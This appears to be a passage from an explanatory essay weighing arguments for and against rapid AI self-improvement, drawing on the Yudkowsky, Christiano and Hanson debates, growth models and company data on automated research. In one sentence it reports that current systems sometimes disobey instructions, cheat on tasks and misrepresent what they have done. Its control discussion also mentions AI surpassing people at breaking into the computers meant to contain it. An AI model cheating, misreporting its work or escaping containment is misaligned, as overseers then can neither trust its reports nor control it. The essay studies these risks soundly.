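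The pile also shows how far this threshold can be from crossover. If an outside source steadily feeds neutrons into a pile with k below 1, then once the radiation settles, the share of neutrons produced by the pile's own reactions equals k. The pile therefore passes crossover at k = 0.5. Even at k = 0.99, when its reactions produce 99% of the neutrons, the radiation levels off and would die away without the source. An AI system could likewise be responsible for nearly all of its own improvement in a process that would die out if people stopped contributing.

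Yudkowsky calls the analogy to a nuclear chain reaction inexact. Neutrons can split one atom after another in the same way, but a programmer can't apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice, so a self-improving system has to keep finding new improvements. Discoveries also have no common unit. He thinks that if improvements set off further improvements regularly enough, one can still ask about the average multiplication factor.

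Readers who commented on the essay also noted that Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers, whereas Yudkowsky had no comparable model of AI. This is a fair criticism. The pile proves that a feedback loop can have a sharp threshold, but it doesn't show how close AI research is to one.

### Mediocre self-improvers

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an influential case for gradual change in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make, so if many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will make it first. Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. On this view, AI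 would transform the world before it became overwhelmingly powerful. He still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a mediocre self-improver would of course come before a good one, but perhaps only a month or an hour before. He compared this to the first nuclear pile to reach criticality, which came just after one that very nearly did. He also denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the biological machinery of human brains but can't get even a tenth of the way to the Moon.

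Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build technology, so that ability could appear suddenly as a by-product of other changes. Engineers are trying to make AI useful at every stage, so he expected its usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point of the example, which is that a modest change in the design of an intelligence can open up a very wide range of abilities, whatever process produced the change.

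A simple calculation helps show what is right in each of the two positions. Suppose that engineers produce one unit of improvement every month, and that the system adds k times the total improvement made the previous month. With k at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the improvement in the third month is 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3 units. After a year, the monthly figures are 7, 12 and 21. After five years, they are 10, 60 and about 3,000. The three loops eventually diverge widely, as Yudkowsky says they can. But for the first few months an observer with ordinary measurement errors could hardly tell them apart, and even the fastest one starts gradually.

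So a threshold can sharply divide long-run outcomes and still leave people a long time to act. How long depends on how quickly k rises and how long each round takes, and the pile provides no information about either for AI. Events so far support Christiano's view that there would be a mediocre stage. Researchers have been building mediocre self-improvers, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, since 2025. This is evidence against the view that the mediocre stage would last an hour. It is weaker evidence about what comes afterwards, because the language models in those systems were frozen, so the systems could not yet change the most important part of themselves.

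### One project against the world

The economist Robin Hanson accepted that tools can improve one another, but he doubted that one project could do this so well that it left everyone else behind. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that planned to improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to improve the set further, and keep the results private until it could dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement among tools are common in history but usually end quickly, and that no more than three have substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

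Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team gave a famous demonstration of video conferencing, hypertext and the first computer mouse the public had seen. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century early and in detail, and he had a skilled team working on this kind of loop. Yet the tools did not make the team radically better at improving the tools, and it dispersed after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should be any different.

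Yudkowsky replied in the comments that competitors differ in "recursivity", meaning how quickly they can use what they produce to improve themselves. He thought this largely explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson was unsure what the term meant and did not see why AI would accumulate advantages any faster than a human team with good tools.

*Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products instead fed its employees, drove them around and organised their thoughts, a 10% improvement in everything might make them nearly 10% more productive. Engelbart's tools were closer to the search engine, because they helped people think but did little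 of the thinking themselves. An AI system that can do research would affect a much larger part of the improvement process, which is a good reason to treat it differently from a mouse or a word processor.

Hanson's objection is still a strong one, because an AI project relies on much more than its own researchers. It buys chips, reads other people's papers and uses other people's software. The reading group modelled a project that starts at a tenth the size of the world and gets most of its improvement from outside. The project doesn't reach crossover until it is as large as the world. Hanson listed things that keep competitors close to one another, such as information leaks, shared standards and dependence on each other's supplies. He expected information to leak more easily, which would prevent the next great innovation from having a single winner.

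The amount of compute companies now have helps explain how one project could rival the world in research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to a working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would supply the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. A leading company employs thousands.

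This workforce does not exist yet. The estimate assumes AI systems that are as good as top human experts and cost no more to run than today's. It also counts compute that the company needs for its customers, and many of the copies would duplicate one another's work. But even when greatly reduced, the estimate shows that a project could outgrow the human research community without first becoming as large as the world economy.

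Premise 2 could also hold without a single winner. If the AI systems at several companies build on each other's advances, they might together contribute more to AI progress than all human researchers, even if none of them improves mainly by its own efforts. Hanson's argument is much weaker against a whole industry in which people gradually stop making most of the decisions than against one small team secretly racing ahead of everyone else.

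### Where crossover lies

Nobody in this debate had quantified the crossover point. A commenter in the 2014 reading group objected that Bostrom had not estimated how much optimization power would grow or where crossover would come. The commenter argued that a project could take over the world only if at least one of these were unusual, and that Bostrom's arguments were too qualitative to show that AI differed in this respect from any other technology. They thought Bostrom had not made his case, but did not claim he was wrong.

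Part of the difficulty is that "mainly driven" can mean several things. Suppose people in a research group think of ten experiments, and AI agents write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. Measured by hours of labour, the agents do nearly everything, but the people make the decisions about what to investigate. A third measure is whose absence would hold up the work, and here the group depends on both. Chan and colleagues think that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. That suggests that human researchers remain essential, even where agents now do most of the coding.

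Control depends more on who makes the decisions than on who does the labour. A company whose systems do 95% of the labour may still choose its own direction. It risks losing control when the systems also make most of the decisions in the learning agenda, such as which experiments to run, which data to train on and which results to pursue.

This version of the argument can still hold if the transition is gradual. The system's share of the work of improving itself could rise from a tenth to nine-tenths without anyone agreeing on when it passed half. But if the change takes years, people can see it coming and decide to keep certain choices for themselves, so anyone making the argument has to explain why people wouldn't do that. Competition is the obvious reason, because a company that waits for human decisions will be slower than a rival that doesn't.

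### What researchers expected in 2025

Some AI researchers already expect companies to face pressure to remove people from AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. One professor predicted that once AI could carry out whole cycles of research, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would do everything they could to remove people from the process.

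Seventeen of the 25 described a gradual path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project on its own, and finally runs the whole project. One researcher at a leading company objected to treating self-improvement as something that doesn't happen today but will one day work. Another expected a threshold of sorts, a "bootstrapping level" at which a model can judge and rank its own answers. After that, the researcher said, human time would no longer limit progress.

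Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily generate many of both. This is close to the distinction between labour and decisions, and suggests that crossover in labour could come well before crossover in decisions.

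Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet sixteen expressed some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds, although only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants offered explanations for this split. Company researchers see unpublished progress at first hand, but their employers want to impress investors. Academics have seen many promises about AI go unmet, but some said that colleagues might think them cranks if they raised the subject.

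These interviews are better evidence of the reasons that researchers give than of how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, who may well have had stronger views than those who didn't take part. They recruited ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. A single researcher developed the categories for the analysis, and an AI model, Claude, sorted participants' positions on the main questions. The interviews also took place before the companies published their 2026 figures.

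### How much AI research AI now does

By Anthropic's count of approved code, AI already does far more than half of the work. Another of the company's measures, the share of R&D work that AI systems complete on their own with only high-level human supervision, is closer to what premise 2 requires. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's account, this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If it kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would pass half early in 2027, though the remaining work may well be harder to hand over.

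OpenAI says in the same paper that practically all its teams use AI assistance, and that agents which can run code help to train, evaluate and secure future models. It doesn't say what share of the work AI does, so its statement can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%.

All of these accounts come from the companies themselves. Anthropic noted in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its own models made the ratings behind the 26% figure. The companies have commercial reasons to look advanced, and outsiders can't inspect the work they count. Chan and colleagues, three of whom are affiliated with Anthropic or OpenAI, call the reporting of such indicators incomplete and uneven.

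AI can also do a large share of the work without making the whole team much faster. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of a research team's time and that AI does four-fifths of it instantly. The team saves 32% of its time, so it works 1/(1 − 0.32), or about 1.5, times as fast. For a tenfold increase, AI would have to do 90% of the team's work instantly, including the parts that involve waiting or deciding. AI may also create work, because people have to check its output. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, and that systems that do well on benchmarks may not make people more productive in practice. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

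There is evidence that AI systems are beginning to help decide what research to do, as well as carry it out. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research. In some situations, the systems also predict more accurately which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. An automated system has produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main conference. The best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only tasks that take experts seconds. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to automate months-long projects around the middle of 2028.

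Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Their judgement is about acceleration, while the most relevant evidence on crossover is Anthropic's 26%. That figure doesn't show who chose the questions, because a person who supervises at a high level may still be choosing them.

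## Returns to research: whether self-improvement speeds up or fades

Premise 3 is that each gain makes the next one come sooner or be larger. Every improvement makes the system a better researcher but also uses up one of the easier discoveries, so whether the premise holds depends on which effect is stronger.

### Reinvesting intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) described whether self-improvement speeds up or fades as a question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A system can use some of its cognitive work to obtain more computing power and better algorithms, which then produce more cognitive work. The return is this extra work. People on both sides of the debate cited the evolution of human ancestors, the improvement of chess programs, and Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They disagreed about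 what this history implied, so Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the returns it assumed as a curve, so that everyone could see which curves the historical record had already ruled out.

The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed an answer in 2010. As Thorstad reports it, his proportionality thesis is that a system's skill at designing other intelligent systems always grows in proportion to its own intelligence. If the thesis holds, a system that designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself has a successor that can manage at least another 10%, and 50 gains of 10% multiply intelligence by 117. But if the thesis is slightly wrong, and each percentage gain is only nine-tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence never gets past about 2.7 times its starting level.

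Chalmers supported the thesis by arguing that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so his success can't show that such returns would last through a long series of improvements. The example also equates intelligence with design ability, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms are right. A better test needs data on research effort and progress, and a model that connects the two.

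### The growth equation

Most recent work borrows a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. When the model is applied to AI, its central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given capability. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

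In the model, efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.7 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, or proportional gain per unit of time:

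(1/A) dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by 29% every time efficiency doubles.

A field with human researchers can therefore grow at a steady rate only by employing more and more of them. How many more depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, r is 1.5, so doubling cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by about 2.8.

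Full automation changes this, because gains in efficiency then add to the research labour. Suppose that a fixed amount of compute, C, runs the AI researchers, and that doubling efficiency allows it to run twice as many. Then L = CA, and substituting this into the growth rate gives

(1/A) dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, and fades if λ is smaller. If they are equal, efficiency keeps growing at the same exponential rate.

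From here on, r means the ratio λ/β. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the equation for dA/dt. The ratio and the exponent are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but they usually have different values. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, for instance, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.25.

Suppose efficiency first doubles in six months. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.84 times as long as the last. The second takes 5.0 months and the third 4.2, and the total for any number of doublings stays below about 38 months. If more duplicated effort reduces λ to 0.375, r falls to 0.75 and each doubling takes about 1.09 times as long as the last.

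| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 5.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.5 months |
| Time for efficiency to rise 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 31 months | 60 months | 91 months |
| Time for efficiency to rise a million-fold (20 doublings) | 37 months | 120 months | 309 months |
| Long run | Infinite at about 38 months | Steady exponential growth | Ever slower growth |

Progress can fade and still be fast: even with r at 0.75, efficiency rises a thousandfold in less than eight years. Accelerating progress would not reach infinity, and Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes it would. He compares the curve to exponential growth in an animal population, which can match the facts closely until overcrowding sets in. A model that holds only briefly may still cover a huge range of abilities. In the example with r at 1.5, it would have to hold for 37 months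 to cover a million-fold gain.

Whether there is a vertical asymptote also depends on the form of the equation. Ord shows that if dA/dt is proportional to A log A, efficiency eventually outgrows every exponential curve but never becomes infinite. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the times don't shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Premise 3 requires only that progress speeds up, so it could be true with or without an asymptote.

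A more doubtful step is the assumption that doubling efficiency doubles research labour. Chan and colleagues consider two ways efficiency could improve. If systems need less compute to run, the developer can run more copies with the same compute, and the assumption is straightforward. If they need less compute to train, the developer gets a more capable system instead of more copies, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is worth. It could be worth a great many, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Ord points out that the model describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

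Most of these models also hold compute constant to isolate the effect of better software. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* does so, and assumes that half of recent AI progress came from using more compute. Software progress would then have to double in speed to make up for compute that had stopped growing.

### Estimates from the history of AI

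The best-known estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by Ho and Whitfill (2025), two researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. They examined computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, since more productive researchers tend to publish more. They measured results using existing estimates of how quickly software had become more efficient. They then used Bayesian statistics to find the range of values for λ and β that could plausibly connect the two.

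Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. All are above the threshold, but the 90% intervals, as Chan and colleagues report them, are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and, for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. Only the interval for language models excludes fading progress, and it does so narrowly.

Chan and colleagues worked out what these estimates would mean after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. If r stays the same and no other bottleneck emerges, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, at which point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

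An average λ of 1.40 is odd, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. In Jones's model λ is at most 1, because it represents duplicated effort. If λ were 1 and r stayed at about 1.4, β would be 0.72 and each doubling would take 82% as long as the last. The tenfold increase would then take 23 months instead of 17. Two forecasters who agree on r, and therefore on whether progress will accelerate, could still disagree considerably about how quickly it will do so.

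Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data is weak. Counting papers on language models leaves out useful work from other fields. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, relies on residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision. Including more academic research might raise the estimates, because academia has probably grown more slowly than AI companies, and slower growth in effort would mean a larger return on it. The measure of results is also crude because it is an average rate of progress over the whole period, so they had to assume that progress was constant.

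Compute is a bigger problem, because it grew rapidly over the same period. Some gains that researchers credit to better algorithms may have depended on larger computers. The transformer, for example, brings much larger gains at high compute than at low compute. Chan and colleagues note that this dependence makes r look higher than it would be if compute stopped growing. But most estimates also ignore improvements made after pretraining, which makes r look lower than it is.

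Ho and Whitfill made another estimate that doesn't rely on papers, using OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. They treated research effort as about two-thirds compute and one-third staff. Each year, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models in general tripled. That puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. If AI researchers multiplied while compute for experiments stayed fixed, one standard adjustment would divide all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates by three, putting them all below 1.

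The model may also not apply at all. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply the number by orders of magnitude within a few years. His equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that an infinite number would finish everything immediately. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries can only come after others. Ho and Whitfill doubt that more statistical analysis of existing data would help much. They propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

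These estimates make acceleration after full automation a serious possibility, and perhaps slightly more likely than not if compute doesn't limit progress. They don't justify more confidence because a reasonable change in method moves r across the threshold.

### How strong the loop is today

The condition r > 1 applies to full automation, which no company has reached. Cunningham and colleagues worked out the condition for a company that still employs human researchers. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort. Progress accelerates without further outside inputs if an initial increase in research effort leads, through this loop, to a larger percentage increase in research effort.

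They assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the compute used to train a model is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling its efficiency has the same effect. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a 4.5-point rise would have to double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

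Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. For AI progress to be in a self-sustaining acceleration, adopting Opus 4.8 would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive. To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points less. At that time, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point. This is below the required 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress isn't yet in a self-sustaining acceleration.

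This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If r is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold drops to about 8% per point, and 9% would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all stages of development. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold would be about 42% per point at the lower growth rate and about 7% at the higher one. The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the latest eight points, each of those points would have added about 17%.

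The other productivity evidence suggests a weaker loop. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that is only 2% to 4% per point. Research also needs more than human labour, so a company whose engineers work four times as fast does research less than four times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues are therefore probably right that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but nobody outside the companies knows how far it falls short.

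The loop seems to be getting stronger. Anthropic compared its models' judgement about AI research decisions with that of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company probably wouldn't devote so much more compute to agents unless it found them useful. But more research compute is also a larger input, so if progress hasn't sped up to match, the return on research effort has fallen. To settle the question, companies would have to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and how many of their technical advances come from AI.

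### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion haven't justified the growth they predict. He is criticizing the strong version, in which sustained growth makes AI far more capable than people. He says weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration. Premise 3 is closer to those claims, but much of his argument still applies to it.

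Thorstad first argues that such growth would be so unusual that the claim needs strong evidence, and that rapid growth often levels off. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to flatten out at about 11 billion by 2100. But population history also shows that growth can accelerate for a long time. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. That pattern eventually broke down, but only after an enormous increase. Thorstad is right that advocates have to supply the evidence, but a long burst of acceleration would be enough for premise 3.

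Thorstad's most important argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI would not solve the problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find whoever does the research.

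The growth equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β. Progress can still accelerate if the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate. In Thorstad's own figures for chips, output doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, and this required an eighteen-fold increase in research effort, or about four doublings. Output therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. Chan and colleagues caution that such figures count capital as well as labour, so r for labour alone would be lower. Still, the returns to effort stayed well above 1 while ideas in chip design became much harder to find.

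Thorstad uses the same history more effectively against Bostrom. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. The model assumes that improvement becomes easier as the system becomes more intelligent. Bostrom supported this by supposing that past systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Assuming constant effort amounts to setting β to zero in the growth equation, as though ideas never became harder to find. The eighteen-fold rise in effort shows that this assumption was wrong for chips. Thorstad's correction removes the support for that very fast model, though a slower acceleration remains possible.

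Recent evidence from AI agents is more favourable to Thorstad than the history of chips is. METR set agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but that their progress had roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors could keep finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are far from conclusive. But if AI agents run out of ideas sooner than people do, adding more copies won't have the effect the model predicts.

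Bottlenecks are another of Thorstad's reasons for doubt. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a similar limit could produce a growth spurt, an acceleration that later stops. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and that AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred. The total falls by just under half, and further work on that process achieves almost nothing. Some components are also close to a natural limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

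Bottlenecks would probably slow an intelligence explosion but not necessarily prevent one. Even a tenfold increase in speed would compress years of progress into months, and AI systems could go on to automate the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both hardware and software research overcomes the bottlenecks from tasks that are hard to automate. They also say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress, so this part of the dispute remains open.

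Thorstad also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them makes circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits apply to hardware, and software can improve on the hardware that already exists. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* examines this scenario, holding hardware constant from the moment AI systems can automate all AI research. Software has limits too, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. The 700-fold improvement since GPT-2 suggests that past improvements were substantial, but it does not show how many remain.

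Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

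But a linear gain can be large or small, depending on the scale. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means a player's expected score is ten times the opponent's, and another 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten again. Points on Epoch's index also rise linearly while compute grows exponentially, and Cunningham and colleagues built this into their calculation. Progress can still accelerate if each point adds enough to research productivity. A company can also use greater efficiency to run more researchers without making any of them more intelligent. Thorstad's observation is a good reason to reject the idea that intelligence automatically grows in step with computing power, but it does not show that the returns to research are too low for progress to accelerate.

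### Narrow skill and broad capability

Even if AI research accelerates, AI's other abilities may not keep up. Self-improvement depends only on the skills needed to improve AI, such as writing efficient code, choosing training methods and running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, and call those that matter to the wider economy broad capabilities. In their model, progress in broad capabilities doesn't feed back into AI research, so research can speed up even if broad capabilities don't.

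Suppose that each doubling of efficiency takes 0.84 times as long as the last, as in the example with r at 1.5. The first doubling takes six months and adds four points to some measure of broad capability, and each later doubling adds 0.8 times as many points as the one before. In the model, efficiency still reaches infinity after 38 months, but broad capability improves more and more slowly, by 0.67 points a month during the first doubling, 0.63 during the second and 0.43 during the tenth. The total gain in broad capability never exceeds 20 points.

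The returns might shrink in this way because many broad abilities, such as designing new drugs, depend on slow and expensive feedback from the physical world, which more efficient algorithms don't supply. A company that judges its systems by AI research benchmarks could also end up with systems that do very well on those benchmarks but much less well elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI agents might keep making measurable improvements to algorithms without finding the breakthroughs that would let models develop research taste or learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations.

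They also describe how narrow progress could turn into broad progress. A system looking for better benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep updating its weights while in use. Either discovery would help in medicine and business as well as in AI research, because each new skill would require less feedback. Nobody can say in advance whether an accelerating research programme would find such a method, but it would be an obvious thing to look for.

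Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, and expect it to cover software, mathematics and other areas where a computer can check the results. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in cybersecurity and mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. But cybersecurity is also one of the areas that matter most for control. An acceleration that left medicine and robotics almost unchanged could still produce systems far better than people at breaking into computers, including the computers meant to contain them.

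## Compute, experiments and cycle time: how fast the growth could go

Most models of self-improvement assume that more AI researchers mean faster progress, with some discount for duplicated effort. But researchers also need chips for experiments, facts that nobody has collected yet, and time for training runs to finish, none of which they can produce just by thinking. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a feedback loop alone does not determine how growth will proceed over time, because shortages of this kind may limit it. Premise 4 is that these shortages would not slow growth to a pace that people can follow.

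### Whether thought can replace compute

AI researchers find out whether an idea works mainly by trying it. They train a small model with the new method, compare it with one trained without it, and repeat the test at a larger scale if the result looks good. This uses a great deal of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. If AI multiplied the number of researchers overnight, they would all have to share the same chips.

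How much this would hold them back depends on how well thought can stand in for compute. A careful researcher may learn as much from one well-designed experiment as a careless one learns from ten. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A standard formula combines them into effective research effort, F:

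F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose that K, L and F all start at 1 and that γ is 0.5. If labour then grows while compute stays fixed, research effort grows as follows:

| Labour multiplied by | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 0.9 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
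| 100 | 1.98 | 7.5 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 88 | 250,000 |
| Infinity | 2 | 512 | Infinity |

With σ at 0.5, infinitely many researchers would only double research effort. With σ at 0.9, compute and labour are still complements, but the ceiling is more than 500 times the starting level. The ceiling therefore depends on how strongly the two complement each other, not just on whether they do. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a passage in which Epoch AI says that how long an acceleration could last also depends on the strength of the complementarity, and that it knew of no good estimate.

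Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to provide one. They first worked out why σ matters. If σ is above 1 and compute is fixed, explosive growth after full automation requires only that r, the returns to research effort, be above 1. If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. They think this fairly implausible, and point out that if it were true, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI.

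Whitfill and Wu use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. The companies are OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, so Whitfill and Wu could look at how far companies shifted from one to the other. In their baseline calculation, which measures compute in the ordinary way, σ is 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

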